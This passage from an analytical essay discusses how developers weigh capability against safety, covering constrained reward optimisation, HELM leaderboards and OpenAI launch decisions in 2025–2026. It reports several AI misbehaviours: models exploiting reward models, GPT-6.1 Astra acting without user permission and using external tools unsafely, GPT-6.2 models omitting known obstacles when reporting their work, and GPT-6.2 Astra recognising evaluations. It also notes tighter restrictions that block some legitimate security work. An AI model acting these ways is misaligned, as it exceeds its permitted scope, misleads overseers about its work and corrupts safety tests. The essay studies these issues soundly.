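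$$\max\; E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C] \leq 0.$$

The program maximises $E[R] - \lambda E[C]$ and adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, so the researchers don't have to guess a fixed weight in advance. $\lambda$ rises when the model becomes too harmful, which makes safety count for more, and falls when the model is comfortably within the limit. However, the limit applies to the average, $E[C]$, so many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones.

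Separate reward models don't remove the faults of learned rewards, because a language model can exploit mistakes in two reward models as well as in one. But with separate scores, the developer can see which one has stopped agreeing with human judgement.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford (2022), applied the same principle to evaluation by reporting accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency side by side, on the same tasks wherever possible. Earlier evaluations had often reported accuracy alone. With HELM, readers could check whether a more accurate model was also more toxic. However, its summary rankings used win rates, so they had the weaknesses of any ranking that depends on which models are included.

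HELM has since become several leaderboards, including separate ones for general capabilities and safety. Its capabilities leaderboard, introduced in 2025, orders models by their average score instead of their win rate, so adding a model no longer changes the order of the others. Keeping safety on its own leaderboard stops a gain in capability from hiding a loss of safety. But each leaderboard still has a headline average, and readers have to check both to see where capability and safety conflict.

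### Launch decisions in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI changed its rules for launches after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the earlier process, in which safety tests could block a launch but dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Before the change, OpenAI used tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

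Under its new rules, OpenAI can also block a launch over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality. It committed to doing so on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if live tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to publish known limitations with each update. In effect, it added minimum thresholds for measures that it had previously let user approval outweigh. It gave no numbers for these thresholds and conceded that some of the qualities can't yet be measured perfectly, so outsiders can't easily check whether a version has met them.

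In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, over concerns about safety and reliability. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model completed complex tasks better than its predecessors, but could carry on without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to external tools when that might be unsafe. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done.

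OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a conflict between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on communicating with users about its work. In an average score, the gain in persistence might have offset these faults. OpenAI instead treated them as reasons to block the release and planned to look for their cause while it refined the underlying model.

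A single failed version is weak evidence that the conflict is a trade-off, as Jain called it. An agent that tries harder when a program crashes and asks first when it lacks permission would do well on both measures. Such an agent may be hard to train, but the two goals don't rule it out.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects to a private company deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection applies to any threshold that a developer sets and judges for itself. A developer under commercial pressure can lower the bar, change the test or decide that a failure was a false alarm, and people outside the company may never learn of it.

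OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, along with a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that Astra was meant to handle difficult professional tasks more efficiently.

Both GPT-6.2 models had regressions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary that the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", which presumably covers this fault. The fault closely resembles one of the two for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 may well have had it to a lesser degree, but OpenAI published no threshold, so readers can't tell how much omission it considers acceptable.

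The models had also become less resistant to jailbreaks in early tests, and OpenAI accepted a loss of usefulness to limit the risk. GPT-6.2 Astra was much better at attacking software than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In a test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the older model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI therefore tightened the models' default restrictions on riskier requests. The company acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate security research, and that both models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks.

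OpenAI has accepted regressions for different reasons. For GPT-6.2, it prioritized preventing cyberattacks over being useful to security researchers. For GPT-5.6 Sol in August, it accepted a significant decline on simulated self-harm conversations because a live test had shown no increase in bad responses. Readers can examine both reasons by asking, for example, how many vulnerable users the live test included or how much legitimate security work the new restrictions prevent.

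GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a version behaves better when it recognises a test, its safety scores will be too favourable, and even a comparison on thousands of paired prompts will have the same error.
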